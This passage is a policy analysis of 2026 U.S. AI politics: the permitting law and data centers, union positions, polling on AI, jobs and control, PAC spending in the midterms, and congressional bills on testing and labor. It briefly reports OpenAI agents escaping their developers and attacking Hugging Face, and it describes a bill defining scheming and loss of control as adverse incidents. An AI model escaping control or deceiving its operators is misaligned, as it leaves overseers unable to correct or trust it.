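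The law is about permits. Blum wrote in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (*Fortune*, 2026) that it speeds up approval of solar farms, power lines and pipelines, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits, and makes it harder for an administration to withdraw a permit. Data centers are not its main subject, but a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening new ones, so Blum considered it very much a data-center bill. It does not regulate AI models, so it has no catastrophic-risk provision.

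To address worries about electricity bills, the law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own power and for the grid upgrades they need. Heinrich's office said this could bring in about $55 billion for transmission lines over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the protections for electricity customers were "token" and called the law a "backdoor bailout" of AI companies.

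Even so, the payment rule made the bill hard to vote against. When 25 senators opposed bringing it to debate on November 9, Newsweek published their names in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). They included Van Hollen, whose bill NABTU had praised in January, and Mark Kelly, who wants AI companies to pay for a workers' fund. The payment rule at least partly met one of Sanders's conditions, since it is meant to keep data centers from raising household bills. There was no progress on his conditions on safety review and workers' share of the gains.

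### Who backed the law and who fought it

The law's supporters included the business lobby and much of organized labor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Key Vote Letter in Support of S. 5653* (2026) urged every senator to vote for it, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, applauded its passage. The Laborers' union, with about 540,000 construction workers, pressed the House to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026). The IBEW, another large construction union, had not yet endorsed the bill by October 7. Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) noted that the union tends to side with utilities.

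The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers, whose members build and repair power plants, asked them to phone their representatives on the morning of the House vote. It gave them a script saying that permitting delays "stall the projects that put Boilermakers to work". The union's *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) also stated that the AFL-CIO supported the bill. If that is right, a federation whose president called the AI race reckless in April spent the autumn backing a law that will probably speed it up. It was siding with the members who had the most at stake in permits more than changing its mind about AI.

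The boilermakers had also signed the 2025 labor letter against overriding state AI laws. AI Now objected that the permitting law overrides the few means states, localities and tribes have to hold technology companies to account. A union can support the permitting law and still oppose overriding state AI laws if it wants states to protect workers from software but does not want anyone to delay a power plant.

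Other unions opposed the bill throughout. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on the climate politics site Hill Heat, listed National Nurses United, the NEA and several public-employee unions among its opponents. Johnson also published letters from the longshore workers' union and the Association of Flight Attendants, whose president, Sara Nelson, asked Congress to write a stronger bill the following year. The NEA and the AFL-CIO, which had shared a stage with Sanders in April, ended up on opposite sides of the most important data-center vote of 2026.

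The two letters hardly use the argument that AI destroys jobs. The longshore union, whose members have fought automation on the docks for decades, objected to faster environmental reviews and to data centers on public land, and it supported a failed amendment that would have kept data centers out of national forests (ILWU, 2026). Nelson wrote that voters who worried about their jobs, communities and health wanted a say, and that the law would silence them. She also called for federal minimum standards for good, safe jobs. Even unions that disliked the data-center boom found it easier to talk about local control than to ask for an end to construction work.

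Johnson did warn about job losses, saying the law threatened tens of thousands of federal employees immediately and, by speeding up the data centers, millions of jobs later. Environmental groups focused on gas. Earthjustice Action (2026) predicted a "gas rush" to power data centers, and Third Act's *Tell senators to oppose the anti-environment BAAJA permitting bill* (2026) reported that 185 community, labor, climate and environmental justice groups opposed the bill.

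The opponents had some success with Democrats, most of whom voted against the bill in the House, where only 46 supported it. In the Senate, 15 Democrats voted for it, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer. Josh Hawley, who had attacked the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, was one of two Republicans to vote no. Opposition to the industry still crossed party lines, but this time it lost because unions also backed the other side.

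The jobs promised from the permitting law are still uncertain. Heinrich's office put them at more than 100,000, while the administration claims the law will unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment. According to Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Whitehouse hopes most of the projects will be renewable, but Trump has shown little interest in supporting those. Construction workers should get some of the work either way.

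### Which workers a jobs argument wins

The warning that AI will take people's jobs appeals most to unions whose members do work that software might take over, such as office staff and teachers. It appeals least to the construction workers building data centers, who are benefiting from the boom now and expect AI to replace bookkeepers long before it replaces pipefitters. The building trades' case is also more concrete, because a construction union can point to a site, a start date and a number of apprentices, while economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced employment at all.

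The two groups are also unequally organized. Most of the young office workers who seem to have lost the most from AI so far have no union, because few software companies, banks or marketing firms are unionized. A jobs message may win their votes, but unlike the building trades, they cannot send a lobbyist to the Capitol.

Democrats had faced a similar problem over climate policy. The Green New Deal of 2019 promised a job to everyone who wanted one, but the AFL-CIO wrote to its sponsors that its promises were "not achievable or realistic". Construction unions had strongly supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which President Biden canceled in 2021. These unions judged climate policy more by the projects it stopped than by the jobs it promised, and they have treated the data-center moratorium the same way.

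The trades have not been hostile to AI safety laws, though. California's Iron Workers backed both SB 1047 and SB 53, neither of which threatened their work, because requiring tests of AI models does not stop construction. Campaigners may therefore keep the trades' support if they ask for testing, audits and incident reports, but will probably lose it if they ask for a halt to construction.

A pause on training frontier models, which Sanders and Weingarten both want, would not ban construction. But companies are building the largest data centers to train and run those models, and a long pause would give them less reason to start new ones. Campaigners who want the building trades to accept a pause will have to say what electricians would do in the meantime.

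## What polls and message tests found, and what candidates did

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI and work, but few put AI among the issues that mattered most to them. A worry can be very common even if hardly anybody votes on it. Campaigners who argue from jobs assume that the argument works on voters, but there is much less research on which arguments change voters' minds. The best-documented AI advertisements of the midterm elections were not about jobs.

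### How many people worry

The fullest figures on jobs come from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats. On March 11, 2026, the firm asked 6,594 people in online panels how concerned they were about various effects of AI. Seventy-nine percent were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses, and the same share were concerned that young people will find fewer openings. Fewer, 56 percent, were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

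Even that 56 percent is probably too high. In the same survey, 52 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year for any reason. Any reason includes AI, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone. Mentioning AI seems to have made people more anxious, and it may have raised the other figures too.

Voters also want protection against losing control of AI, even when poll questions don't mention work. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6 percent disagreed. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, so the survey's forced choices are a better guide. By 78 percent to 8, voters chose mandatory standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and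 against AI that evades human control, over no regulation, which would leave users responsible for anything illegal. They also chose the same standards over a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 percent to 21.

Both firms used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, recruits its panel by random sampling, and it interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent held that view, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*,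 quoted a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

These results seem to conflict with the 2025 Seismic poll, in which extinction came last among the public's AI worries and job loss came fairly high. But the Seismic poll made people rank their worries, while AP-NORC respondents could call everything important. "Human control" is also much milder than "extinction", and someone may want it because of a rude chatbot or a self-driving car. The interviews took place less than two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for slower development. Campaigners can probably get as much agreement by talking about control as about jobs, but not by talking about human extinction.

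Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, about 2,000 of them in the United States. They showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and randomly varied the features to estimate how much each one mattered. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation, and this preference was about as strong for AI in the workplace as for AI in policing or war.

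Respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. This could be a problem for economic framing, because a catastrophic-risk provision depends on government enforcement, and people who think of AI mainly as something their employer uses may be readier to leave the rules to business. However, the experiment did not test a jobs message, and this result pools seven countries with very different governments.

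### How much they care

In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue. Jain (2026) reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, based on interviews with 3,008 voters between May 29 and June 3.

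That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Rounding makes the comparison approximate, but people who said AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than voters overall to care about it as a political issue. Many of them may not have meant their answer very seriously.

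Blue Rose similarly found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other in the previous year. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The libertarian magazine pointed out that practically nobody would have named them in 2024.

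Jain thinks opinion could change abruptly once people feel AI's effects, but he said that anyone who claims to know the political consequences is lying. He compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. In the poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose bans in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already used most. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters.

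Campaigners already have public agreement on a shutdown switch and mandatory tests, so they do not need an economic argument to win it. They lack voters who will punish a legislator for voting against these measures. An argument about jobs might help them win such voters, since a plurality in the NBC poll put the cost of living first, and Blue Rose advises Democrats to present AI as part of that problem. But tying AI to household budgets could make voters care more about AI without making them care more about testing frontier models.

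### ITIF's case against the Blue Rose survey

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favors light regulation of technology, attacked the Blue Rose deck as a Democratic campaign tool. The questions Blue Rose printed support only some of the complaints in ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda*.

Blue Rose asked people whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving the companies incentives to out-innovate the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers won by 58 percent to 20, with 22 percent unsure. ITIF fairly objected that the question is worded as if companies can gain only at workers' expense, and that it leaves people who want both innovation and help for workers with no answer to choose. But when the AP-NORC Center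 let people rate each goal separately, about eight in ten gave high priority to protecting workers, against about half for promoting innovation. The loaded wording therefore did not create the preference for protecting workers, though it may have widened the gap.

ITIF also charged that Blue Rose primed people by describing an economy "rigged for the elite" and then counted their agreement as proof. The survey dates are evidence against this. On December 8 and 9, 2025, Blue Rose asked 6,265 people whether America was rigged. Three months later it asked a different sample about AI and jobs, and nothing in the deck suggests that this second group heard about rigging first. The language about rigging appears in the firm's commentary, which respondents would not have seen.

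ITIF has a stronger case when it says that Blue Rose confused general anxiety about prices with anxiety about AI. The deck opens with the claim that voters see the cost-of-living crisis and AI as "one unified threat". Voters may well connect the two, but none of the deck's tables reports a question that asked them to, so the pollsters made the connection themselves.

ITIF accused Blue Rose of selectively burying the finding that 44 percent of Americans are optimistic about AI's development and 41 percent pessimistic, while leading with the 69 percent who think smarter-than-human AI would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, and neither is in the opening summary. ITIF was itself selective, because it did not mention that the slide also shows 18 percent optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. The two similar questions about optimism got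 very different answers in one January survey of 8,559 people, so neither side should rely heavily on either.

The most serious charge is correct. The deck includes a sample video script that opens by saying AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The script cites no source, and the figure goes far beyond even Amodei's warning of 20 percent unemployment. If a safety group copied the claim, the industry could easily rebut it, and the group's warnings about weapons and loss of control would lose credibility too.

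Blue Rose used such scripts in survey experiments. Between January 2025 and March 2026 it tested more than 1,000 short videos to see how much each raised support for Democrats, and it found that populist messages about AI did best. This is stronger evidence than a poll because it measures a change rather than an attitude, but the change was in support for a party. The sample script promises a replacement job, income protection of up to $250,000, health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. It doesn't mention safety tests, incident reports or a shutdown requirement, so a Democrat could follow the firm's advice and win without promising voters anything on catastrophic risk.

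### From present worries to catastrophe

In the summer of 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried the approach that many safety campaigners hope will work. It planned to begin with what people already dislike about AI, use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then ask for regulation. The firm held focus groups on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear in a script.

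Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message in four steps. It starts with current problems, which are jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It moves to an emerging problem, the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. Then it raises future dangers, in which people use AI to cause catastrophes or to control others, or AI itself threatens people. It ends with six policies:

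- The Energy Department tests AI systems for risks.
- AI labs must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for a crisis.
- The government tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

The message begins with jobs, but none of the six policies is a worker provision. A union official might reasonably notice that the message uses members' fear of unemployment to build support for a kill switch and never mentions unemployment again.

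In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophes, which fits the AI Policy Institute's numbers. But the script failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, even though it talked about jobs and children first. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people would believe the men who run the companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing.

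Between rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect", and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed real. People brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, as long as the firm described specific measures rather than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

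Engagious had not expected to need a real event, and its account suggests that the event mattered more than the opening about jobs. Neither round isolated the effect of jobs, because the script always mentioned them alongside data centers, children and other complaints. The comparison between rounds is also loose, because different groups heard the two scripts and the firm had made other changes. It acknowledged that the dangers sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had fallen flat, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants. Focus groups can show why an argument fails, and this one probably did, but they cannot measure how many voters the revised argument would win.

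Even so, the finding is useful to campaigners who have been using concerns about jobs to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe. A worker who believes that AI threatens office jobs has no particular reason to conclude that it might escape from its developers, while an actual escape is evidence of that risk for anyone.

### Whether one fear pushes out another

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a common criticism of the safety movement, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about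 a range of concerns.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their larger concern. This suggests that unions can join safety groups in a campaign about loss of control without making their members' problems look trivial.

Leicht worries about the reverse effect, that attention to present harms will displace concern about extinction. The experiments were not designed to test this, and their results can't simply be reversed. Present harms were already uppermost in people's minds, so a warning about extinction had little chance of displacing them. Concern about extinction starts out weaker and might be easier to displace. A survey of the public also can't establish what legislators will give up in a negotiation.

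### Money in the 2026 elections

Groups that favor stronger AI rules outspent the industry in direct spending on congressional races, although supporters of regulation had expected the reverse. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the progressive Higher Ground Institute, counted $44.4 million from these groups and $27.9 million from industry super PACs. Most of the $44.4 million came from Public First, which relies heavily on Anthropic's money and is led by Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has one PAC for each party. The Republican one is called Defending Our Values. The Democratic one is called Jobs and Democracy, which puts jobs first even though the network's purpose is to get safeguards on advanced AI.

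| Group | Who is behind it | Activity in the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists; OpenAI's president | Backed candidates of both parties, mostly in safe seats | Lost its three main competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic and people who work there | Backed candidates of both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-company employees; two teachers' and professors' unions | Opposed five candidates | All five lost |
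| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaign veterans | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

The largest fight was over the primary in Manhattan's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records and put the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Either total is more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on primaries that year.

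Bores, the candidate the industry had singled out, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent its rival almost two to one and still lost. Neither side can claim that voters in the district accepted or rejected its view of AI, since both top candidates favored safety rules. The defeat could still frighten other state legislators considering a bill like the RAISE Act, and that deterrent effect may have been worth $8 million to the industry.

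Leading the Future was much more cautious in the fall. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centers and to AI systems whose makers "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The few large investments did badly. In South Carolina, two PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

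### The Guardrails Alliance and its demands

The Guardrails Alliance was the most direct attempt to use workers' unease about AI to influence elections. Gage lists its funders as including AI-company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Unions did not fund the joint letters and declarations of the same year.

On October 7, Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertisements, worth $1.2 million. They targeted two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Leading the Future had backed all three. The same day, Guardrails Action threatened to oppose politicians who would not commit to safety regulation.

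A commitment to "safety regulation" is broad enough that a candidate could satisfy it with a bill on children's chatbots. Gage puts the Guardrails Alliance in a faction she calls AI populists. She separates this faction from the safety movement because its members think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. The group told reporters that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". A politician can do what the group asks by returning the industry's checks and still vote against mandatory testing.

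The alliance had one clear success that did not involve voters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, whom the alliance had helped to rally. The workers had leverage because their employers needed their skills, and they were campaigning for stronger AI rules rather than for their own jobs.

### The last week in four House districts

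On October 29, five days before the election, a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in advertisements attacking Republican incumbents in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan over preemption. All four had voted in May 2025 for the budget bill that contained the ten-year freeze on state AI laws (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). The group had already put $2.5 million into advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

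Tomorrow Together chose the subject after commissioning polls in the four districts from Workbench Strategy. Voters there were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about data centers, and they trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points. A month earlier, the AP-NORC Center had found the parties almost level nationally, with 39 percent trusting neither. Private polls for a Democratic group are not neutral evidence, but the group had reason to want accurate results because it was about to spend its own money based on them.

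The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests why preemption made a good target. Only 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half wanted states to regulate until Congress passed a law, and 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules with no such limit. The results are less helpful to the coalition that fought Trahan's draft, because the most popular answer could be consistent with a bill that replaces state laws with federal ones. That depends on how respondents understood the question, which did not describe any particular federal law.

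All four House incumbents and both senators lost. With the Guardrails Alliance's five targets, that made eleven defeats out of eleven, though only ten people lost because Husted was on both lists. Gage warned against reading much into this. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the targets were Republicans in competitive races. Gomez, a Democrat, is the exception, but his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist running in a good year for the left, which may explain his defeat even if AI played no part.

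### What the results say about jobs

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that candidates who promised AI rules had won, and that Democrats should use their new majorities in both chambers to pass those rules. She wrote that people want to know, among other things, who is responsible if an AI agent hurts them, whether the government can protect them from AI-enabled attacks, and whether their job will exist in five years.

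Public First's record is a problem for her first claim because party predicts the results much better than a candidate's position on AI does. The network supported candidates in both parties who it thought would back safeguards. The Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won, while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

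The exit polls are consistent with both a large and a small effect. In NBC's poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Most people who opposed a data center near them voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed one, and they still mostly voted for Republicans. CBS News (2026) also reported that economic issues in general hurt the president's party. A voter angry about electric bills might blame data centers, the president or both.

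Nearly all local ballot measures restricting data centers passed, but Reason magazine noted that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine explained that Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could not set themselves apart. The Democrats who focused on data centers may also have been running in harder districts.

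The election hardly tested the jobs message. Tomorrow Together attacked a vote on state laws, Andrews attacked data centers, and the most expensive race was between two candidates who both favored AI safety. The reported exit-poll questions were about data centers, which people dislike mainly because of electricity prices. Someone who voted against a data center may never have thought about whether AI will take office jobs. To learn what effect a jobs message has, a campaign would have to run it in some districts and a different AI message in similar ones, then ask voters about safety rules as well as candidates.

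The research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 posts and 3,868 press releases, up to mid-October, from 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* that jobs and the economy was the most common topic in the press releases, followed by technology. When these Democrats wrote about technology, they most often discussed data centers and phone bans in schools.

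## What the bills in Congress contain

If economic demands were pushing catastrophic-risk provisions out of federal law, there should be signs of it in Congress. A testing duty might disappear between drafts as a layoff clause appeared, or a sponsor might drop a safety bill to concentrate on a jobs bill. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Most of the main ones deal with either frontier models or workers. Three proposals have combined the subjects: Sanders's data-center moratorium, a testing bill that counts damage to the labor market among AI's risks, and the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, which lost its workforce title before the sponsors formally introduced the bill.

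### A testing bill that covers labor markets

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers to submit the largest models to the Energy Department for testing. Its five sections include safety and labor clauses.

Section 2, which gives the reasons for acting, lists "healthy labor and other markets" among the things AI puts at risk, along with national security, public safety, economic competitiveness and civil liberties. It then states that the program's purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base later rules.

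Under Section 3, the bill covers any system that a developer trains with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's two bills. It has no revenue threshold, so a startup without customers would have the same duties as Google. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it.

The same section of Hawley's bill defines an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming (in which an AI system deceives the people who run it), and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". By contrast, no amount of unemployment could count as a catastrophe under SB 1047 and SB 53.

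The drafting is loose, though. A court might read the word "and" to mean that an incident must damage civil liberties, competition and labor markets together, which would make the labor part nearly useless. The sponsors' remarks suggest they meant each harm to count by itself.

Section 4 requires developers to take part in the testing program and to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) when the department asks. Nobody may release a covered model without complying, and the fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a company that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release its model.

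Section 5 requires the Energy Department to set up the program within 90 days and to estimate how likely each model is to cause an adverse incident. Its testers would attack the models as a skilled criminal might. Within 360 days the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for licensing and for monitoring the use of AI hardware. The plan must assess whether AI could escape human oversight, threaten humanity's existence, or harm economic competition, "including in labor markets". The program must also develop options for handling superintelligence, up to nationalization. It ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

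The bill has a strong catastrophic-risk provision by federal standards but no provision for workers. It does not require layoff notice, fund retraining or limit workplace software. It also does not override state laws. The government would study labor-market harm, but the study would not directly give workers anything.

Adding labor markets to the list removed none of the bill's safety duties, at least on paper, but it could draw some attention away from them. The bill authorizes no money, so tests of a model's economic effects would compete with tests for weapons and loss of control. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so its staff should be able to judge whether a model gives useful help with a bomb. It is much less clear how they would test a model's effect on wages, which depends on how employers use the model after release. They could measure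 how many office tasks it can perform, but that would not show how many people would lose their jobs.

Both sponsors mentioned labor when they promoted the bill. According to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, Hawley said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and "labor protections" take a back seat to AI, although his bill contains no labor protections. Blumenthal promised scrutiny of "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". Safety groups described the bill differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation summarized it as testing for weaponization and loss of control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the bill "an exciting step toward preventing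 catastrophic and existential risks".

### The jobs bills

Five weeks later Hawley put his main labor proposal in a different bill, with Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley cited forecasts that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Keeping the reporting requirement out of the testing bill probably helped both bills, since a company can object to quarterly layoff reports without having any view on loss of control.

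Warner also addresses AI safety and jobs in one program but in separate bills. In July 2026 he presented a package of bills on safety testing before release, a workforce transition fund, data centers and consumer AI agents, according to the newsletter and podcast The Framework (2026).

Hawley and Warner's bill is one of six that members introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 with the explicit aim of measuring or addressing AI's effects on employment. The others include the AI Workforce Training Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. The research organization GovAI reviewed the six in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* and found that they mainly aim to collect better data and support training. Neither aim would limit layoffs or give workers a say in how an employer uses AI, and neither concerns the safety of frontier models.

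GovAI was unsure that the bills would achieve their goals. Employers may not be able to tell reliably which layoffs AI caused, a serious problem for a law like Hawley and Warner's, which would rely on companies for its data. Pilot programs, grants and tax credits may also grow too slowly if AI disrupts work faster than earlier technologies did. GovAI advised Congress to strengthen existing support such as unemployment insurance and to plan for the possibility that AI drastically transforms the labor market.

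Two Democratic bills from the fall of 2026 would expand support for workers. Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23. It would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). This trigger avoids the problem GovAI raised, since nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would go further by charging the AI industry for training, benefits and jobs.

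Senator Mark Kelly's bill has the clearest labor support of any in this group. He quotes endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the AFT and from the heads of two Arizona locals, one of grocery workers and one of Teamsters. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under two presidents, liked the bill's expansion of national service jobs, which he thought could give a start to young people whom AI is squeezing out of entry-level work. The employment data look worst for those workers. Randi Weingarten began her endorsement by calling innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin", but the fund she endorsed would pay for jobs and training, not for testing models.

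### How the workforce title disappeared

The Great American AI Act is the best test of crowding out, because its sponsors published a draft with both kinds of provision and then revised it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists 22 sections in the workforce title, more than in any of the other three titles, and 11 in the title on frontier AI. Only one of the 22, the layoff notice, would have put a duty on private employers. The rest would have paid for scholarships, teacher training, surveys, forecasts and studies, or asked companies to share data voluntarily.

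On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with Democratic and Republican cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, describes the new bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". The bill omits the draft's workforce title. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls what remained the "frontier-oversight core" of the draft.

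The safety duties became tougher after the draft, in which the main ones applied to developers with revenue above $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lowers that threshold to $50 million but covers only developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over three years. All covered developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. For those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a federally licensed organization would also judge whether the framework is good enough. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which under SB 53 each company designs for itself.

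The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's and does not include unemployment. Economic effects could still matter in the bill's test for acceptable risk, which treats a company's safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definitions do not specify which benefits count. A developer could presumably include the money businesses would save by using the model, while the jobs they cut would not count as part of the risk.

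In this case the draft lost its worker provisions but kept its safety provisions, the opposite of what the crowding-out conjecture predicts. The most likely reason is that the House normally sends bills on layoff notices and job training to a different committee from bills on AI developers. The phrase "Commerce-focused portions" suggests that the sponsors divided the draft by committee.

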